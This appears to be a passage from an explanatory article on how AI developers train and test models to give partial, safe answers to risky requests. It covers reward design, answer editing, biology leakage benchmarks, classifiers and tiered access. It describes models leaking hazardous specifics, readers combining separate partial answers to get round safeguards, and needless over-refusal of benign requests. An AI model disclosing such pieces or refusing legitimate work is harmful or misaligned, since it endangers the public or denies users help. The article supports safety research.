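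OpenAI trained its earlier models to answer a request in full if they judged it acceptable and to refuse it otherwise. Yuan and colleagues illustrate the drawback with two requests about setting off fireworks from a distance. Both were for the same technical figures, but one read like an engineering exercise and the other sounded more suspicious. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model trained this way, answered one in full and refused the other.

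The wording of a request is weak evidence of what the answer would let someone do, so safe-completion focuses on the answer. OpenAI changed its policy on crime to match. Models previously had to refuse if the user seemed to want advice or instructions for wrongdoing. Under the new policy, the test is whether the response would "materially lower the barrier to harmful action". A model can now give a broad overview of common car theft methods, but not detailed help with stealing a car.

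The request still matters in one situation, when a user states a clear intention to cause harm. The model should then refuse to give even general information that the policy would otherwise allow.

GPT-5's answer to the fireworks question is a good example of a partial answer. It leaves out all the figures, but it refers the user to safety standards, a licensed technician and the manufacturer's data, and offers to set out the calculation with the numbers left blank. The residual context is large because the user learns which figures are missing and who has them, which is what a professional planning a display needs. A model answering a question about a dangerous virus probably couldn't give as much help with where to look.

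### How the training works

In the first of two training stages, the model learns from examples. To create them, the researchers attach the relevant part of OpenAI's policy to a request and tell a reasoning model to consult it before answering. Another model discards unsafe answers. The researchers then remove the policy from the requests and train the new model on the remaining reasoning and answers, so that it learns to apply the policy from memory.

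The examples include full answers to harmless requests, and general answers without operational detail to requests on restricted subjects. Where even a partial answer would be unsafe, the example is a polite refusal with a reason and a suggested alternative.

The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes many answers and training makes the high-scoring kinds more likely. Two other models do the scoring. One rates safety (*s*) from 0, for a severe or definite breach of the policy, to 1, for full compliance. The other rates helpfulness (*h*), also from 0 to 1. An answer can earn a high helpfulness rating directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by offering good alternatives. The final score is

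reward = *h* × *s*

The ratings in this table are invented to show the effect.

| Answer to a risky request | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Flat refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Refusal with useful alternatives | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| General answer without the dangerous detail | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.70 |
| The same answer plus one borderline detail | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 |

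Because the formula multiplies the two ratings, an answer with a severe breach receives no reward, however helpful it is. A flat refusal receives little, so training encourages the model to offer something useful that is also safe. Yuan and colleagues describe the aim as being as helpful as possible while "strictly adhering" to the policy, but the last row suggests that the formula is slightly less strict. A mild breach can still increase the reward if it makes the answer helpful enough. How often this happens depends on how harshly the safety model scores borderline answers.

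The safety model's task is also harder than RedAct's, which starts from a list of the items to protect. OpenAI's policy describes kinds of help, such as step-by-step guidance and troubleshooting, so the safety model has to identify which detail in an answer is dangerous.

### Comparing GPT-5 with o3

Yuan and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 anonymised requests from ChatGPT users, all on sensitive subjects. More than half were about illegal activity. Each model answered every request four times. A reasoning model then classified each request as benign, dual-use or malicious from the wording alone, marked each answer as safe or unsafe under OpenAI's policy, and rated the safe ones for helpfulness from 1 to 4.

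The reasoning version of GPT-5 gave safe answers more often than o3, by 9 percentage points on dual-use requests and 10 on malicious ones. Its safe answers were also more helpful in every group. However, GPT-5 differs from o3 in design, training data and general ability, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from safe-completion.

The researchers trained two experimental models that differed only in their safety training. One learned to refuse and the other learned safe-completion. The safe-completion model was safer on dual-use requests and about equally safe on the rest. On malicious requests, its safe answers scored more than a point higher for helpfulness than the refusal model's. Some of that gain comes from the scale, which gives a flat refusal the lowest score by definition and an answer with only safety advice a 2.

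A separate test used 620 requests related to biological harm, including some that only looked dangerous, which were there to catch needless refusals. GPT-5 was again safer and more helpful than o3. But the two experimental models were equally safe on these requests, and the safe-completion model was more helpful by about half a point. GPT-5's greater safety in biology may therefore come more from its other improvements than from safe-completion.

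The evidence that safe-completion makes failures milder is stronger. A reasoning model rated how harmful each unsafe answer was, based on the severity and likelihood of the harm. Among o3's unsafe biology answers, 42.7% were moderately or highly harmful. For GPT-5 the figure was 14.7%, including 3.7% that were highly harmful. GPT-5 also gave fewer unsafe answers overall, so moderately or highly harmful answers fell by more than these percentages suggest. The experimental models differed in the same direction, so the training itself probably explains part of the improvement.

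### What the graders could and couldn't see

Yuan and colleagues also asked people to compare pairs of answers to 2,000 requests about illegal activity. Three to five reviewers judged each pair without knowing which model had written which answer.

| Model | Answers that reviewers rated safe | Comparisons in which reviewers found it more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental model trained to refuse | 87% | 30% |
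| Experimental model with safe-completion | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 | 90% | 56% |

The reviewers rated half as many GPT-5 answers as o3 answers clearly unsafe. For the experimental pair, safe-completion reduced clearly unsafe answers by a third. When the reviewers weighed safety and helpfulness together, they also tended to prefer the safe-completion models.

The reviewers had a good record on office-type work and used their own judgement instead of OpenAI's policy. This makes them a useful check on the automated grading, but it doesn't show that they had expertise in chemistry or virology. Someone without technical training can see that an answer contains no quantities, but can't easily tell whether an expert would need those quantities.

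The graders in these experiments judged only what the answers contained, and no person or model tried to infer what had been left out.

### Editing the finished answer

*Beyond Refusal* tested the other approach, in which the model writes an answer and then edits it. The system, SemSIEdit, first tells the model to be cautious. A second model, the evaluator, then marks any sensitive passages and explains what is wrong with them. An editor rewrites those passages, and the evaluator checks the new version. The cycle stops when the evaluator finds nothing more or after a few rounds.

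The cautious instructions accounted for most of the fall in leakage from 78% to 51% of answers. They reduced leakage to 55% before any editing, and editing removed only another four percentage points. *Beyond Refusal* studies three of the models more closely and shows that the benefit of editing varied widely between them.

| Model | Answers that leaked: no protection | Instructions only | After editing | Usefulness out of 10, before and after | Average length in characters, before and after |
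|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 37% | 28% | 8.96 → 8.58 | 1,202 → 1,393 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57% | 27% | 19% | 6.06 → 4.76 | 1,479 → 394 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 98% | 92% | 90% | 3.96 → 3.65 | 4,391 → 1,247 |

GPT-5 tended to replace a sensitive passage with an explanation, so its answers grew longer and stayed nearly as useful. Llama mostly deleted text. It had the lowest leakage of the three, but its answers shrank by almost three quarters and lost about a fifth of their usefulness. Gemma, the smallest model, cut nearly as large a share of its text as Llama and still leaked in 90% of its answers, so shortening an answer isn't enough if the model can't tell which parts are sensitive.

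More rounds of editing didn't always help. Llama's leakage rose from 16.5% after two rounds to 19% after three. The process used two to four times as much computing as an ordinary answer, which would cause a noticeable wait in a chat.

The researchers also tested one small model with step-by-step reasoning on and off. With no protection, reasoning raised leakage from 74% to 84%, perhaps because the model became better at combining harmless public facts into a sensitive conclusion. With SemSIEdit running, reasoning lowered leakage from 47% to 42%. A reader could also use a reasoning model to combine public facts and fill in gaps in redacted text.

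GPT-5 graded the answers, and people who checked a sample of its judgements fully agreed with it on 77% of the unprotected answers and 91% of the edited ones. A larger problem is that SemSIEdit deals with private facts about people, claims that damage reputations, and falsehoods that could endanger the public. Correcting a falsehood can make an answer both safer and more useful, but a dangerous method is harmful because it is accurate, so an editor can only blur it or cut it. GPT-5's small loss of usefulness may therefore understate the loss from editing hazardous answers.

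### Grading biology answers by how usable they are

Most safety tests mark an answer as either safe or unsafe. *BioDisclose* (Zhu, Liu and Gu, 2026) instead grades answers on a four-level scale. At the first level, the system refuses or redirects the user without giving any relevant technical information. Second-level answers give general ideas. Third-level answers give specifics, such as materials, quantities or some of the steps, and fourth-level answers set out a complete procedure. An answer that refuses at first but then gives specifics counts as third-level.

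The researchers wrote 24 scenarios in six areas of biomedicine and turned them into 480 requests. They sent these to five commercial AI systems and collected 2,400 answers. The requests were meant to test the systems' resistance, so the results don't show how often ordinary users receive such information. The answers fell into the following groups, with shares averaged across the five systems.

| Level of detail | Share of answers |
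|---|---|
| Refusal or safe redirection | 59% |
| General ideas only | 5% |
| Some specifics, but no complete procedure | 34% |
| Complete procedure | 2% |

The most cautious system gave specifics or a complete procedure in 9.2% of its answers, and the least cautious did so in 64.0%. Complete procedures were rare in every system, making up between 0.2% and 5.8% of answers.

These results give some support to both sides of the argument about partial answers. Complete procedures were scarce, which fits the idea that modern systems fail mildly. But when a system gave any relevant information, it included specifics about seven times in eight, so it seldom gave the general answers that safe-completion aims for on restricted subjects.

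That ratio is approximate because a program graded the answers, and it was most likely to be wrong near the boundary between general ideas and specifics. Two people who checked 250 of its grades agreed with 91% of them, but found that about 15% of the answers it had placed in the top two levels belonged lower. Some helpful general answers may also have counted as safe redirection.

The grades describe how detailed an answer is. Zhu and colleagues didn't check whether the details were correct or would work in a laboratory, so a confident wrong figure counts the same as a right one. The scenarios also vary in how much harm they could cause. Some concern misuse of human tissue samples or breaches of the rules on animal experiments, which are serious but wouldn't start an epidemic.

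One part of the study comes closer to measuring leakage. For each scenario, the researchers listed five details that would make an answer significantly more useful to someone pursuing it. The people who checked the 250 grades also recorded which of the five each answer disclosed. But if an answer disclosed two of them, the score alone wouldn't show whether a reader could work out the other three.

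### What guards biology and cybersecurity answers now

OpenAI still uses safe-completion. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with that model in September, has a section on safe-completion in both the model's chat answers and its work as an agent. The *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), on a model released in October, has a similar section. According to the *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, the model was better than its predecessor at responding safely to unsafe requests and at avoiding needless refusals. It also improved in cases where the danger came from the wider context rather than an explicit request.

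For the most dangerous subjects, however, OpenAI adds several other safeguards. In November it released GPT-6.2 Astra, which it rates "High" for its abilities in biology and chemistry and "Critical", a higher level, in cybersecurity. According to the system card, quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI has applied its "strongest safeguards yet" to the model.

According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company trains the model to refuse some cybersecurity requests, uses separate programs called classifiers to monitor for misuse while the system is running, and looks for further signs of abuse afterward. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the standard version of that model refuses more advanced cybersecurity tasks, and that OpenAI initially limited access for such work to a selected group.

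Biology has a similar combination of safeguards. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an outside test of versions of the model with the same abilities but different safeguards. One unreleased version had no biological safeguards, so the testers could examine the model's own refusals separately from the classifiers around it. Every version with the full public safeguards refused SecureBio's misuse task throughout the assessment, and OpenAI strengthened the model's own refusals after the testers' early feedback. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists "trust-based access" among the safeguards for GPT-Rosalind-6, its life-sciences model for scientists.

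Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published in September, describes one model released in two forms, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, with different levels of safeguards. Fable 5.1 is for general use and has extra safeguards that stop it from performing certain high-risk tasks in subjects such as biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic introduced the two forms in June with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In April, it had given the first Mythos model only to a limited group of cybersecurity defenders and companies that supply critical software.

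Fable 5 uses classifiers to detect both restricted biology requests and harmful output. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, when a classifier detects either, the system passes the request to Opus 5, a capable model with less knowledge of biology. The user can therefore still get an answer when Fable 5 is blocked from giving one. This also avoids the main difficulty of redaction, because Opus 5 can't reveal, even indirectly, information it doesn't have. It still has some knowledge of biology, though, so it needs its own safeguards.

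In biology and cybersecurity, the companies therefore supplement partial answers with refusals and classifiers to stop the most dangerous requests, and they reserve some fuller help for approved users. At OpenAI, safe-completion seems to mainly affect the much larger number of requests that are sensitive but not catastrophic.

Blocking whole exchanges also stops some legitimate requests. Anthropic says it accepted this tradeoff because misuse of Fable in biology could be catastrophic. Giving approved users more help restores some of the lost usefulness, much as tiered access does for sensitive research data. But someone has to check each applicant, and a student or a researcher at a small laboratory may find it harder to qualify than a large company. Approved users can also pass on what they learn.

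### Whether an answer can be judged alone

The best argument for partial answers is that they don't require the model to distinguish students from attackers, since both get the general explanation without the operational detail. If the model makes a mistake, the result is also likely to be less harmful than a full set of instructions.

Critics object that the same answer can be harmless to one reader and valuable to another. Zhu and colleagues argue that the main failure in their tests was the gradual release of pieces of technical information, which may become useful when a reader combines them with outside knowledge. Under OpenAI's policy, the test is whether an answer would materially lower the barrier to harm, but that depends on what each reader already has.

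Readers can combine an answer with what they learned from earlier ones. Suppose a chatbot must not reveal the oven temperature for a sponge, and a baker knows only that it is a multiple of ten between 150°C and 210°C. In one conversation, the chatbot says that the sponge stays dense below 175°C, which leaves four possibilities. In another, it says that the top burns above 185°C, which on its own would also leave four. A grader who sees either answer alone might reasonably pass it, but a baker who has both can work out that the temperature is 180°C.

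A provider can reduce this problem by judging whole conversations and by looking for patterns across a user's conversations afterward. But it can't see what the user has learned elsewhere, and the wide range in the BioDisclose results suggests that some competitors' chatbots may be far less careful.

A defender of partial answers could reply that this is true of every safeguard. A refusal doesn't remove what a reader already knows either, and if the missing pieces are easy to find elsewhere, the partial answer may have made little difference. The critics' evidence is also incomplete. Zhu and colleagues tested each request separately, so their results don't measure how much a reader gains from several answers together. Under Glukhov and colleagues' mathematics, leakage can add up across answers, but the amount will depend on the subject and the reader.

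How much this uncertainty matters depends on the worst possible outcome. If partial answers about car theft occasionally help a thief, the harm is limited, and the benefit to everyone else may easily outweigh it. If the answers are about a pathogen that could cause an epidemic, the harm from one reader who fills in the missing details could outweigh the benefit to all the honest readers.
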